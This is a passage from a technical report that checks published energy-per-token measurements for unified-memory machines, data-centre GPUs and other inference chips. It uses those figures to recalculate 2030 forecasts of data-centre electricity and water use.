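The power figures for the M4 Max look too high. Dividing accuracy by accuracy per watt gives about 353 watts for all four Qwen3 models in the main comparison. The same calculation gives 171 watts for gpt-oss-120b, and other tables list 240 to 305 watts. Saad-Falcon and colleagues say they measured only the GPU, yet Apple gives a maximum of 145 watts for a whole M4 Max machine, though a somewhat smaller one. The developer who measured a 179-watt rise for a whole machine saw only 65 watts of it in powermetrics.

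The result at a batch size of 1 depends on this. For Qwen3-8B, the paper's figures imply that the M4 Max used 15,100 joules per question and took about 43 seconds, while the B200 used 6,600 joules. If the whole Mac drew between 145 and 185 watts for those 43 seconds, it used only 6,200 to 7,900 joules. The B200's figure excludes the rest of its server. With Epoch AI's factors for servers and networking, it would be about 11,500 joules, and the Mac would have used 0.5 to 0.7 times as much energy as the B200.

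The B200 figures are doubtful too, but in the opposite direction. The B200 answered only about 1.6 times as fast as the M4 Max, although its memory is nearly 15 times as fast. Better software could presumably reduce its time and energy considerably. The test therefore does not show which machine uses less energy for a single request.

The SN40L comparison is harder to check because Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe how they measured power on NVIDIA, AMD and Apple hardware, but not on SambaNova's.

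The tests also included longer tasks in which models used tools over several steps. With the same models, the M4 Max used 2.2 to 3.3 times as much energy per task as a server with eight H100s. The Mac ran compressed versions of the models, which should have reduced its energy use, but its reported power was again between 245 and 305 watts. If the Mac had drawn 145 watts, the ratio would have been between 1.0 and 1.9.

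### What happens when the GPU serves many users

Saad-Falcon and colleagues increased the batch size on the B200 from 1 to 64. The chip's power rose from 255 to 883 watts, but it answered so many more questions per second that energy per question fell about 12-fold with Qwen3-8B, from 6,449 to 548 joules. With gpt-oss-120b, it fell about 20-fold. This larger reduction is surprising because gpt-oss-120b is a mixture-of-experts model, and larger batches make it read more experts. Fixed energy overhead may have dominated when the B200 handled one question at a time.

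Even with the corrections above, batching gives the GPU a clear energy advantage. Including the rest of the server raises the GPU's figure from 548 joules to about 950, while the Mac needs 6,200 to 7,900. The Mac therefore uses 6.5 to 8.3 times as much energy, compared with 28 times in the original figures.

With the server factors included, the B200 GPU would use less energy per request than the Mac once it handled two requests together. This estimate assumes that part of the B200's energy is shared equally among the requests in a batch and the rest is fixed for each request. The two B200 measurements then imply about 6,000 joules of shared energy and 450 joules for each request. The exact crossover depends on the assumed Mac power, but a public service would normally run much larger batches.

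Fonał also concludes, though without measuring it, that the Apple chip's advantage largely disappears when a GPU serves many users. Kannan and colleagues likewise limit their claim to a single user.

Unified-memory machines can run several requests together, but none of the five tests reports their energy use with a larger batch. Batching would lower their energy per token too, though the M3 Ultra would gain less than the GB10 because, with 4-bit weights and short contexts, its arithmetic units would start to limit throughput at a batch of only about 8.

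A single user can get some of the benefit of batching through speculative decoding, in which a small draft model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass over its weights. Fonał tried this on the M2 Pro with three draft models. With the best way of translating between the models' different token sets, predicting two tokens at a time changed average speed by −25% to +6%, and predicting four reduced it by 30% to 54%. If power stayed about the same, energy per token rose in most of these cases.

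This may be partly a software problem. In one of the better four-token tests, each cycle took roughly 300 milliseconds. Reading the draft model took about 20 milliseconds, and one pass through the large model should take about 67. Neither memory bandwidth nor the draft model's size explains most of the remaining time.

### Savings from smaller models

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also estimate that combining Macs with cloud GPUs could save 60% to 80% of the energy, although they find the Mac less efficient. They simulated a day with 80.2 million questions. In the baseline, an H200 answered all of them using Qwen3-235B at a batch size of 16. In the alternative, software sent the easier questions to M4 Max machines running models of 4 to 20 billion weights and the rest to the H200.

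With perfect sorting, the Macs took 80.7% of the questions and energy use fell by 80.4%. A more realistic sorter that was right 80% of the time cut energy use by 64.3%, and one that was right 60% of the time cut it by 48.4%. Missorted questions went back to the large model, so answer quality stayed about the same.

The researchers attribute most of the saving to the smaller models, since the hardware itself works against it in their tests. The energy ratio has two parts:

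energy ratio = (small model on GPU ÷ large model on GPU) × (small model on Mac ÷ small model on GPU)

The first part is the saving from a smaller model, and the second is the effect of the hardware. By their figures, the Mac uses 2.3 times as much energy as the B200 to run Qwen3-8B when the B200 handles one question at a time, and 28 times as much when the B200 handles a batch of 64. An operator who kept the small model on the batched GPU would keep the first saving and avoid the Mac's extra energy use.

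But smaller models alone probably can't explain an 80% saving on Macs. The saving nearly equals the share of questions moved to the Macs. If those questions were of average length, the Macs used only 0.3% of the baseline energy to answer four-fifths of the questions.

Memory traffic makes a reduction of more than 99% very unlikely. At a batch size of 16, the H200 reads about 82 experts per layer plus the weights that every token uses. This comes to about 154 billion weights per step, or 9.6 billion per token. A Mac running Qwen3-8B for one user reads 8 billion per token. At the same precision, the Mac therefore moves almost as much data per token as the H200 does with a model 29 times as large. The Mac does less arithmetic, but the true saving could still be small.

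Choosing the best of more than 20 small local models for each question gave acceptable answers 88.7% of the time, compared with about 71% for the best single model. On the hardest reasoning questions, local models failed about 95% of the time. The tests covered questions with a single reply, and another language model judged the chat answers.

For the 2030 forecasts, savings from smaller models should be counted separately from savings from unified-memory hardware. Data centres could run smaller models on the GPUs that the forecasts already assume, so those savings should not be attributed to unified-memory machines. The IEA's High Efficiency Case combines smaller models with a possible move to edge devices, and these tests support the first much more strongly than the second.

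## Energy measurements of data-centre inference systems

In the tests of unified-memory machines, each machine served one request at a time, whereas GPUs in a data centre serve many users at once. A new machine would lower the 2030 forecasts only if it used less energy than GPUs shared in this way. InferenceX, an open-source benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis runs continuously on more than a thousand chips, is a useful public source on those GPUs.

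### Speed per user and tokens per megawatt

InferenceX runs the same work on each system at many levels of load. At each level it records throughput (the tokens per second that the system handles for all users) and interactivity (the tokens per second that a single user receives). A heavier load means larger batches, which raise throughput but make each user wait longer for the next token.

Generating text faster for each user can take much more energy per token. In one configuration in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising each user's output speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut throughput from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second per GPU. If the GPU's power stayed the same, this tenfold increase in speed took about 30 times as much energy per token.

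The older InferenceX tests use a fixed prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000. The newer test, AgentX, replays recorded coding sessions for an hour at each level of load. To build it, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (*AgentX*, 2026) recorded SemiAnalysis staff using coding agents, mainly Anthropic's Claude Code, and selected 393 sessions. They replaced the private text with stand-in tokens but kept the length of each request, the pauses while tools ran, and the pattern of repeated text.

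A coding agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step, so the median request in AgentX has 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. The server has already processed most of that input and can reuse the stored keys and values if they are still in memory. AgentX therefore tests memory capacity and the software that manages the cache as much as it tests the chip.

### GLM 5.3 in joules

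SemiAnalysis publishes results for GLM 5.3, an open Chinese model with 744 billion weights, on NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. At 130 tokens a second per user, the rack handles 17,187 tokens a second per chip and 8.107 million per megawatt. Dividing one by the other gives the power that SemiAnalysis assigns to each chip:

power per chip = 17,187 ÷ 8.107 million per megawatt = 2.12 kilowatts

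energy per token = 2,120 watts ÷ 17,187 tokens a second = 0.123 joules

The table repeats the calculation for higher speeds and for AMD's MI355X, a competing GPU, which comes out at 2.09 kilowatts.

| Speed per user (tokens/s) | GB300, tokens/s per chip | GB300, joules per token | MI355X, tokens/s per chip | MI355X, joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 17,187 | 0.123 | 9,599 | 0.218 |
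| 177 | 9,535 | 0.222 | 5,720 | 0.365 |
| 224 | 5,558 | 0.381 | 4,325 | 0.483 |

A user who wants text 72% faster costs the GB300 three times as much energy per token.

The table gives provisioned energy, which is the power budget of the whole facility divided by the token rate. SemiAnalysis' *Energy per token* distinguishes this from measured energy, which comes from the chips' own sensors during the run and leaves out everything else. The provisioned figures use the same power per chip in every row, but real power changes with load. In the Stanford tests described earlier, a B200 drew 255 watts with one request and 883 with 64, so energy probably rises more gently with speed than the table suggests. In August, Quilici and colleagues were still collecting power readings for AgentX.

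Provisioned energy suits a forecast of capacity, because the building must be able to supply that power. Measured energy plus an allowance for the rest of the site is better for forecasting annual consumption. NVIDIA advertises power-management software that fits up to 40% more GPUs into the same megawatts, which could raise tokens per provisioned megawatt by up to 40% without changing the electricity used per token.

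The 2.12 kilowatts per chip is also low compared with the forecasts. It is 1.5 times the GB300's rating of 1,400 watts, while Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.44 for the similar GB200 rack. With that multiplier, each chip would account for 3.4 kilowatts and each token for 0.20 joules. Cooling explains only part of the gap, since Epoch AI's factors already give 2.4 kilowatts before any allowance for the building. Combining SemiAnalysis's energy per token with Epoch AI's gigawatts therefore mixes two different estimates of the power used by the equipment around each chip.

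Most of the tokens in this calculation are cached input. The GB300 result at 130 tokens a second comes from about 48 simultaneous sessions. Even if all 48 users received text without a pause, all the chips together would generate only 6,240 tokens a second. The rest of the 17,187 per chip is input, most of which the chips did not have to recompute.

At 0.123 joules per token, a request with the median 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens would use about 17,600 joules (4.9 watt-hours), or 40 joules per output token. If the server found 99.2% of the input in its cache, which SemiAnalysis gives as the median ceiling, it had to process only about 1,600 tokens, including the output, at 11 joules each. At a 92% hit rate, roughly what an eight-GPU B300 server achieved with another model, it would have processed 11,800 tokens at 1.5 joules each. The GB300's 0.123 joules per token is therefore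 not comparable with the 2 joules per token of an Apple laptop chip, which is calculated from newly generated tokens only.

For some systems that run prefill and decode on separate chips, InferenceX reports results that divide the power of only one group of chips by the tokens. This makes the systems look more efficient than they are in comparisons with servers that do both jobs on the same chips.

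### Gains from one GPU generation to the next

NVIDIA has advertised up to 50 times more throughput per megawatt for the GB300 than for its Hopper generation, the H100 and H200. The figure depends heavily on the test. NVIDIA reports a gain of up to 40 times over the H200 when running DeepSeek R1 with the fixed prompt. In AgentX, it reports gains of up to 15 times with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about 80 times with Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights.

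Quilici and colleagues attribute the 80-fold gain partly to the size of Kimi K3, which Hopper struggles with, and partly to the fact that NVIDIA and the maintainers of the serving software had not concentrated on tuning Hopper for it. Using an older model, *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compared newer racks with a well-tuned H100 system and still found up to 55 times the performance for the GB200, at 75 tokens a second per user. Large gains over Hopper are therefore real at some speeds. They come from the chips, from 4-bit arithmetic, and from linking 72 GPUs closely enough to share one very large model.

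The cloud company CoreWeave reported the first measurements of Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, and found that it produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, traced the tenfold figure to a comparison with a GB200 running software from 2025. They compared CoreWeave's results for DeepSeek R1 with their own up-to-date measurements of Blackwell.

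| Speed per user (tokens/s) | Rubin compared with GB300, July 2026 software | Rubin compared with GB200, 2025 software |
|---|---|---|
| Low speeds | About 2 times (up to 100 tokens/s) | Under 3 times |
| 150 | Between 2 and 4 times | About 10 times |
| 200 | About 4 times | About 6 times |
| 300 | 5.4 times | GB200 cannot reach this speed |

At 300 tokens a second, Rubin produced 96,446 output tokens a second per megawatt, or 10.4 joules per token. Rubin's output per megawatt was 5.4 times the GB300's, which puts the GB300 at about 56 joules per token. Ibarra and colleagues attribute the size of the gap at this speed to the GB300, which can barely reach 300 tokens a second, and only with very small batches. They had not verified CoreWeave's figures, which came from a single pre-production rack.

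In August 2026, NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* raised the claim for Rubin to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt. The figure is for DeepSeek V4 Pro in AgentX at 160 tokens a second per user. It is NVIDIA's own measurement, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed it. On the fixed test, Rubin's lead at about that speed was between two and four times. Rubin's larger, faster memory should help more with long agent sessions, as Ibarra and colleagues expected, but the jump to 30 times also suggests that the GB300 was close to its limit with this larger model.

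NVIDIA's later figure is lower. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports more than ten times the previous generation's performance per watt on agent work in MLPerf, an industry benchmark. SemiAnalysis had added Rubin to InferenceX by early November.

### Why the largest ratio is not a fleet average

A forecaster needs the efficiency ratio for all the work a fleet does, and the slow, heavily batched work gains least. Suppose that GB300 racks use half of their electricity on traffic where Rubin is twice as efficient and half on traffic where it is 30 times as efficient. If all of this traffic moved to Rubin, the first half would use 25% of the original total and the second 1.7%, a 3.75-fold improvement overall. Even if the second half needed no energy, the improvement would be only fourfold.

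The highest ratios may apply to traffic that hardly exists on the older machines. An operator with GB300s has little reason to sell a service at a speed where each rack can serve very few users. When Rubin arrives, the operator can offer that speed for the first time, but doing so saves little electricity because the GB300s used little at that speed.

A newer system can perform worse than an older one at some speeds. In SemiAnalysis' *B200 vs GB300 NVL72*, the GB300's throughput per chip is 5.2 times the B200's at the lowest of three speeds, 2.8 times at the middle one and 0.76 times at the highest. Patel and colleagues found the same pattern for the GB200 and attributed it to batch size. When few users share the system, the work fits on eight GPUs, so linking 72 brings little benefit.

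Software also complicates the comparison. With one serving program, the B200's throughput doubled at some speeds between October 2025 and February 2026. An efficiency ratio between two chips can therefore halve within months. Such improvements also reduce the energy that GPUs already installed need for the same work.

Benchmarks also keep the machines busy, whereas under Smith and colleagues' assumptions, idle power makes up about half of an H100 inference server's average draw. A replacement that used a thirtieth of the energy for the work itself but idled at the same power would therefore save only 47%. The operator could save more by installing fewer machines, if those could still handle the busiest hours.

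### Google's figures for a Gemini prompt

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, August 2025) reports that the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant uses 0.24 watt-hours (864 joules) of energy and 0.26 millilitres of water. These figures are for a working fleet, including idle machines. Google runs Gemini on its own TPU chips, which are separate accelerators with high-bandwidth memory.

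| Part of the system | Watt-hours per median prompt |
|---|---|
| TPUs at work | 0.14 |
| Host processors and their memory | 0.06 |
| Idle machines kept ready | 0.02 |
| Cooling and power conversion | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.24 |

The whole system used 1.7 times as much energy as the active TPUs. Epoch AI's factor of 2.44 is much higher, but it applies to peak power rather than energy over time. Counting only busy accelerators gave a figure of 0.10 watt-hours, so the choice of what to count can alone more than double a published figure.

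Energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year. Google attributed a factor of 23 to model improvements and a factor of 1.4 to keeping machines busier. Crediting the whole fall to TPUs in a forecast would greatly overstate what new hardware can do.

The water figure covers only on-site cooling. Generating 0.24 watt-hours of electricity would consume another 0.27 millilitres at the rate used earlier for American electricity without hydropower, 1.11 litres per kilowatt-hour. The rate implied by Shehabi and colleagues, 4.5 litres per kilowatt-hour, would raise that to 1.1 millilitres.

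The figure is a median for text prompts, so it leaves out images and video and gives little weight to long requests. Multiplying it by the number of prompts would understate the fleet's consumption. One AgentX request on a GB300, at 4.9 watt-hours, would use about 20 times as much as the median prompt. The two figures come from different models and accounting methods, but if agent requests become much of the traffic, a median based on chat will soon be out of date.

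### Other chips for inference

The most detailed energy results for a new inference chip come from OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). OpenAI designed Jalapeño with the chip company Broadcom and tested it on the fixed-prompt version of InferenceX. OpenAI reports input and output tokens per second per kilowatt of the chips' rated power.

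| Model | Jalapeño | NVIDIA Blackwell | Ratio at peak throughput | Ratio at Blackwell's top speed per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 85,448 | 44,960 (GB200) | 1.9 | 54 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 19,641 | 11,781 (GB300) | 1.7 | 104 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18,195 | 11,862 (GB300) | 1.5 | 56 |

With DeepSeek R1, the same two chips differ by a factor of 1.7 or 104, depending on the speed. The factor of 1.7 is a much better guide for bulk work.

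The token rates were measured, but the power figures are the chips' rated values. Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts and its sustained draw never exceeded 550. If the GB300 also ran at about 79% of its rating, the ratios are unchanged; if it drew its full 1,400 watts, Jalapeño's advantage is at least 27% larger. Shan, Xie and Nanos (*OpenAI Jalapeño*, 2026) watched the runs in OpenAI's laboratory but did not carry out the full set of tests and had seen no AgentX results. They consider Rubin a fairer comparison than Blackwell because both Rubin and Jalapeño use the newer HBM4 memory. Jalapeño was still ahead per megawatt when compared with CoreWeave's July figures for Rubin. They expect most of Jalapeño's production late in 2027.

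Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, has independent speed results but not yet comparable energy results. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, tested it with the 397-billion-weight model Qwen3.5. At 20 tokens a second per user, Ironwood handled 9,364 tokens a second per chip, about 5% more than a B200 or B300. It delivered at least 50% more tokens per dollar than they did, almost entirely because of its lower price. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026), in *The Iron(wood) Throne*, later ran AgentX on Ironwood and again ranked the chips by cost. These rankings do not give an energy ratio, because a cheap chip can use a lot of electricity.

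Less evidence is available for Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. Amazon advertises that servers with the third generation are about four times as energy-efficient as those with the second, but this is a manufacturer's claim, and SemiAnalysis was still preparing to add Trainium to InferenceX in November.

Qualcomm and Intel have announced inference accelerators with low-power memory, which makes them the data-centre hardware most similar to unified-memory desktops. Qualcomm's AI200 card has 768 GB of LPDDR, and the company specifies 160 kilowatts for a full rack. Intel's chip, code-named Crescent Island, has 160 GB of LPDDR5X. These figures are all specifications, and energy per token cannot be calculated from a rack's power without its token rate. LPDDR does not use less energy per bit than HBM, so any saving would most likely come from holding larger batches for work that can wait, as in the modelling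 by Karfakis and colleagues.

Other companies avoid external memory as far as they can. The CS-3 from Cerebras, a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, has 44 GB of memory on the chip and reads it at 21 million GB a second, according to the company's specifications. Reading a weight over such a short distance should take little energy. But GLM 5.3 takes up about 372 GB at 4 bits per weight, so its weights alone would need nine of these processors, and all nine draw power while they wait for one another. The speed of such machines can be understood from their specifications, but their energy use per token still has to be measured.

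### What a unified-memory machine has to beat

In OpenAI's tests, a GB300 running DeepSeek R1 at peak throughput processed 11,781 input and output tokens a second per kilowatt of rated chip power. There were eight input tokens for each output token, so one output token and its share of the prompt took 0.76 joules in the chips. For the whole facility, the figure is 1.2 joules using SemiAnalysis' 2.12 kilowatts per chip, or 1.9 joules using Epoch AI's multiplier.

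GLM-5, a model of similar size, reads about 21 GB of weights for each token at 4 bits, according to SemiAnalysis. A Mac with an M3 Ultra chip has a memory bandwidth of 819 GB a second, so it could generate at most 39 tokens a second for one user. At the machine's maximum power of 270 watts, that is 6.9 joules per token. At 100 watts, the guess used earlier for a small model, it would be 2.6 joules. Neither figure includes the energy used to process the prompt. The model would also need two machines with 256 GB of memory each. Under the assumptions most favourable to the Mac, it uses about 1.4 times as much energy per token as the GB300, and at full power it uses up to six times as much.

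The Mac's 6.9 joules per output token is not comparable with the 56 that a GB300 needs at 300 tokens a second, because the Mac cannot reach that speed, or even the 84 tokens a second at which the published GLM 5.3 curves begin. With models of this size, unified-memory desktops can compete only for slow work, which GPUs can do in large batches at their lowest energy per token. To be the better choice for that work, the desktops would also have to run batches, and use less than the GB300's 1.2 to 1.9 joules per token.

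## Recalculating the 2030 figures with different inference hardware

The estimates below are this report's own calculations of how far different inference hardware could change the 2030 forecasts. They start from McKinsey's 219 GW figure because McKinsey separates inference from training and other computing. The calculations hold the amount of AI work fixed, although cheaper computing may lead people to use more of it.

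### Where hardware enters the forecasts

The same improvement in hardware would change some forecasts a great deal and others hardly at all.

| Forecast | Where hardware enters | Effect of a machine that needs half the energy for the same work |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Number of chips, with constant power per chip | None, unless factories make fewer chips or chips that draw less |
| Epoch AI's chip count | Rated power and the overhead multiplier | Lower only if power per chip or overhead falls |
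| EPRI, based on computing | Computing per watt | Halves the capacity needed for the work that moves |
| EPRI, based on spending | Watts bought per dollar | Almost none, if a watt of hardware costs the same |
| Smith and colleagues, IEA | Servers shipped and power per server | None until one of these inputs changes |
| Water forecasts | Electricity use | Falls with electricity, if cooling and power supply stay the same |

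McKinsey's *AI power* attributes the range in its earlier forecast partly to the mix of chips and the balance between cloud and edge computing, but does not give the effect of each. The forecasting model is unpublished, so outsiders can only adjust its result.

### Four cases

The adjustment needs three numbers:

change in capacity = inference capacity × share moved × (energy ratio − 1)

Inference accounts for 93.3 GW of the 219 GW. If a quarter of it moves to machines that need half the energy, the change is 93.3 × 0.25 × (0.5 − 1), or −11.7 GW.

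| Share of inference moved | Energy ratio | Change in capacity | New total | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.5 | −11.7 GW | 207.3 GW | −5.3% |
| 50% | One third | −31.1 GW | 187.9 GW | −14.2% |
| 100% | 0 | −93.3 GW | 125.7 GW | −42.6% |
| 25% | 1.4 | +9.3 GW | 228.3 GW | +4.3% |

The third row is the limit. Even if inference took no energy at all, training and other computing would still need about 126 GW.

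The formula assumes that power for the whole site falls in proportion to the energy needed for the work. By Epoch AI's factors for a GB200 rack, other server parts and networking use 0.74 watts for every watt the GPUs use. If a new chip halves only the power used by the GPUs, the total for the computing equipment falls from 1.74 watts to 1.24. The energy ratio is 0.71, and the first case saves 6.7 GW.

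### Energy ratios that the measurements support

For data-centre chips, a ratio of about 0.5 is plausible. OpenAI's results for Jalapeño on bulk work imply 0.53 to 0.67 against Blackwell, and Rubin's lead over the GB300 at low speeds implies about 0.5. A ratio of one third fits Rubin only at roughly 100 to 200 tokens a second per user. The second case is therefore much less likely than the first, because it requires half of all inference capacity to serve traffic at those speeds.

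Unified-memory desktops have ratios below 1 mainly when the GPU also handles one request at a time. The corrected ratios for an M4 Max against a B200 were 0.5 to 0.7 when the B200 handled single requests, but 6.5 to 8.3 when it ran batches of 64. The ratio of 1.4 in the last case is the most favourable estimate for an M3 Ultra running a very large model. At a ratio of 6.5, moving a quarter of inference would add 128 GW.

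Phones also share one pool of low-power memory between their processors. In *The Battery Price of edge AI*, Guégain and Coignion (2026) tested 18 versions of small models (1 to 4 billion weights) on an iPhone 14, a Pixel 8 and a server with an A100. They asked the models for texts of 100, 500 and 1,000 words and measured the energy drawn from each phone's battery. Unlike Apple's powermetrics tool, this method includes the memory and the screen.

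The phones used about three times as much energy per token as the A100 did when it processed 100 prompts together. When the A100 processed one prompt at a time, it used more energy per token than the phones, and 5.4 times as much as it did with batching. The result supports the same conclusion as the desktop tests, with a more complete measurement of the small device.

The server figure covers only the CPU and GPU. On average, moving a model to the batched server cut energy per token by 48% from the iPhone and 65% from the Pixel, so the phones used about 1.9 and 2.9 times as much energy per token as the server. These ratios fall to about 1.4 and 2.0 with Guégain and Coignion's allowances for charger losses, server networking and cooling. However, their PUE of 1.56 is high for an AI data centre. With the Berkeley researchers' estimate of 1.145, the ratios are about 1.8 and 2.7.

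All these ratios compare a new machine with an existing GPU, but the forecast needs a comparison with the GPUs that companies would otherwise buy in 2028 to 2030. If a new chip uses half as much energy as a 2026 GPU, and GPUs become 1.4 times as efficient each year, the chip will use about as much energy as a new GPU by 2028. If GPUs improve at the slower rate of 1.26 times a year, the ratio rises to 0.79 by 2028 and the first case saves 4.8 GW. The ratio stays at 0.5 only if the alternative hardware improves as fast as GPUs do.

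### Equipment already installed

Operators will not replace all their machines at once. McKinsey's growth rate for inference implies about 38 GW of capacity by the end of 2027, so operators could still choose different hardware for the remaining 55 GW of the 2030 total. SemiAnalysis expects most Jalapeño production late in 2027, which makes a switch to it in 2028 realistic.

If a quarter of the remaining 55 GW moves at a ratio of 0.5, the saving falls from 11.7 to 6.9 GW. In the second case, it falls from 31.1 to 18.4 GW, and inference that used no power would save 25% of the world total instead of 43%.

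Retirements could restore some of the saving. If AI servers last five years, as Smith and colleagues assume, all those installed by the end of 2025 will need replacing by the end of 2030. Replacing all of them with the new mix from 2028 onwards would open another 21 GW to that mix and raise the first case's saving to 9.5 GW. This is an upper estimate, because some servers would need replacing before 2028.

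Reusing old training machines for inference, which McKinsey says operators can do, could have the opposite effect. At McKinsey's growth rate for training, training capacity would be about 34 GW at the end of 2027. If operators moved 20 GW of that to inference, only 35 GW would remain for new inference machines, and the first case would save 4.4 GW.

### Electricity and water

The original 11.7 GW saving comes to 51 TWh a year at a load factor of 50%, which assumes inference sites are as busy as the average data centre. Under Smith and colleagues' assumptions for 2030, an inference server averages about 30% of its rated power, which would reduce the saving to 31 TWh. If the new machines also drew as much power when idle as the GPUs they replaced, the saving would be about 14 TWh.

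Saving 51 TWh of electricity would save about 36 billion litres of cooling water, at the 0.7 litres per kilowatt-hour implied by Rystad's cooling forecast. It would also save about 500 billion litres used in generating the electricity, at the UN University's rate of 9.9 litres per kilowatt-hour. That rate probably overstates the saving because it includes evaporation from existing reservoirs, which would continue anyway. The rate for American electricity without hydropower, 1.11 litres per kilowatt-hour, gives a saving of 57 billion litres from generation, or roughly 90 billion with cooling included.

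These conversions also assume that the cooling method stays the same. On a grid without hydropower, the 100 MW example site needed 530 million litres of water a year with warm-liquid cooling and 1,310 million with a cooling tower. If its operator replaced the liquid-cooled racks with machines that used half the energy but needed a cooling tower, total water use would rise by 24%, to about 655 million litres a year.

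### How much the other assumptions matter

At a load factor of 50%, McKinsey's 219 GW of capacity would consume 959 TWh in 2030. The table shows how much other assumptions change that figure.

| Assumption | Alternative | Change in annual consumption |
|---|---|---|
| World capacity | 200 GW (JLL) or 290 GW (Gartner) | −83 or +311 TWh |
| Load factor | 40% or 60% | −192 or +192 TWh |
| Growth in inference | 4% to 7% a year instead of 35% | −280 to −297 TWh |
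| Overhead multiplier for AI chips | 2.0 instead of 2.5 | −136 TWh |
| Inference hardware | 50% moved at a ratio of one third | −136 TWh |
| Inference hardware | 25% moved at a ratio of 0.5 | −51 TWh |
| Inference hardware | 25% moved at a ratio of 1.4 | +41 TWh |
| Inference hardware, from 2028 | 25% of new capacity moved at a ratio of 0.5 | −30 TWh |

A load factor of 40% gives 767 TWh and one of 60% gives 1,151 TWh. The difference is more than seven times the saving from moving a quarter of inference at a ratio of 0.5. Operators could measure their load factors today, so better reporting could narrow this range without new hardware.

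The row for the overhead multiplier is hypothetical, because McKinsey does not say which multiplier it uses. If it used 2.5 for its 155.5 GW of AI capacity, changing to 2.0 would remove 31.1 GW. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop language models, uses 2.09, which would remove about 26 GW. Changing the multiplier corrects the estimate for the same equipment but saves no electricity.

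The inference share affects the saving but not the 959 TWh. At 30%, the low end of the range in McKinsey's text, the first case saves 8.2 GW and 36 TWh. The share would also be 30% if AI made up half of all workloads, as JLL's *data center outlook* suggests it could, and inference made up 60% of AI workloads.

Slower growth in inference has a larger effect than any of the hardware cases, but McKinsey's estimate of that slower growth combines hardware gains with smaller models and limits on construction. The general rate of GPU improvement can matter just as much, since the two efficiency rates in EPRI's study led to world totals that differed by 80 GW.

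### Published studies that vary efficiency

The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* tests the effect of better hardware and software together, so its scenarios do not isolate a switch to other inference machines. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, come closer. They added AI computing to GCAM, a model of the economy, energy supply and climate, and calculated its electricity use in the United States as:

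electricity = computing operations × energy per operation

AI data centres would use about 420 TWh in 2030 if energy per operation stayed fixed. In a slow-improvement scenario, chips become 2.8 times as efficient every ten years. In a rapid-improvement scenario, data-centre performance doubles every 2.34 years until 2035.

If those gains began in 2023 and the amount of computing stayed the same, they would reduce the 420 TWh to about 200 in the slow scenario and 50 in the rapid one. Kim and colleagues consider electricity demand in the rapid scenario implausibly low and use it only as a stress test. Their figure for energy per operation combines chips, networking, storage and cooling, so the model can't separate the effect of a better GPU from that of a different kind of machine.

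Matching observed electricity use required doubling the energy per operation taken from the literature. That correction is as large as the effect of halving the energy used by all AI work, including training.

*Green AI Carbon Optimizer* (2026) gives an even wider range for world AI consumption in 2030. Its moderate scenario comes to 134 TWh, but changing two scaling parameters gives results from 28 to 530 TWh. Varying PUE from 1.1 to 1.6 has a smaller effect. The range is too wide to help much in estimating the likely total, but it shows how easily broad growth assumptions can hide differences between inference hardware.

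At a much smaller scale, *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) estimates that a university with 20,000 students would need 287.4 MWh for AI inference in 2030 if it used AI heavily, compared with 17.3 MWh in a conservative estimate for 2026. Keeping consumption at the 2026 level would require inference to become almost 17 times as energy-efficient. A ratio of 0.5 would still leave the university using about 144 MWh.

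### Work that moves to users' devices

A company could install unified-memory machines in its data centres, or people could run models on their own computers. In the second case, the work disappears from a data-centre forecast whether or not it saves energy:

change in data-centre capacity = −inference capacity × share moved

Moving a quarter of inference to users' devices would remove 23.3 GW from the data-centre total, or 102 TWh a year at a load factor of 50%. If the devices used 1.4 times as much energy for the same work, they would consume 143 TWh a year. The data-centre forecast would fall by 11%, while the world's electricity use would rise by 41 TWh a year.

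Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge that local inference moves energy use to consumer power grids. Part of any reduction in the IEA's High Efficiency Case could likewise be electricity use that has moved to households and offices.

Spreading the load can still help local grids. *Certificates without Electrons* (Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian, 2026) simulated moving inference from large cloud sites to smaller data centres nearer to users. The demand added in one grid zone fell from 162 to 4 megawatts. This 98% reduction applies to that zone, not to the total electricity used for AI. The smaller sites would also still count as data centres, unlike laptops and phones.

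Moving inference from data centres to home computers can reduce water use even when it increases electricity use. Home computers need no cooling towers, but generating their electricity still consumes water. If data-centre cooling uses 0.7 litres per kilowatt-hour and home computers use 1.4 times as much electricity for the same work, the move saves water only if generation consumes less than 1.75 litres per kilowatt-hour. Total water use falls by about 26 billion litres a year if generation consumes 1.11 litres per kilowatt-hour, but rises by more than 330 billion if it consumes 9.9 litres. Neither result includes air conditioning to remove the computers' heat in summer.

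### Making the extra machines

The energy ratio covers running a machine, not making it. Manufacturers and researchers publish more about the carbon emissions of manufacturing than about its energy use, but emissions are not always proportional to energy use. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports that manufacturing accounted for a small share of the primary energy behind the Moshi speech model but a larger share of its greenhouse gas emissions, mainly because chip factories release fluorinated gases and use chemicals with high emissions.

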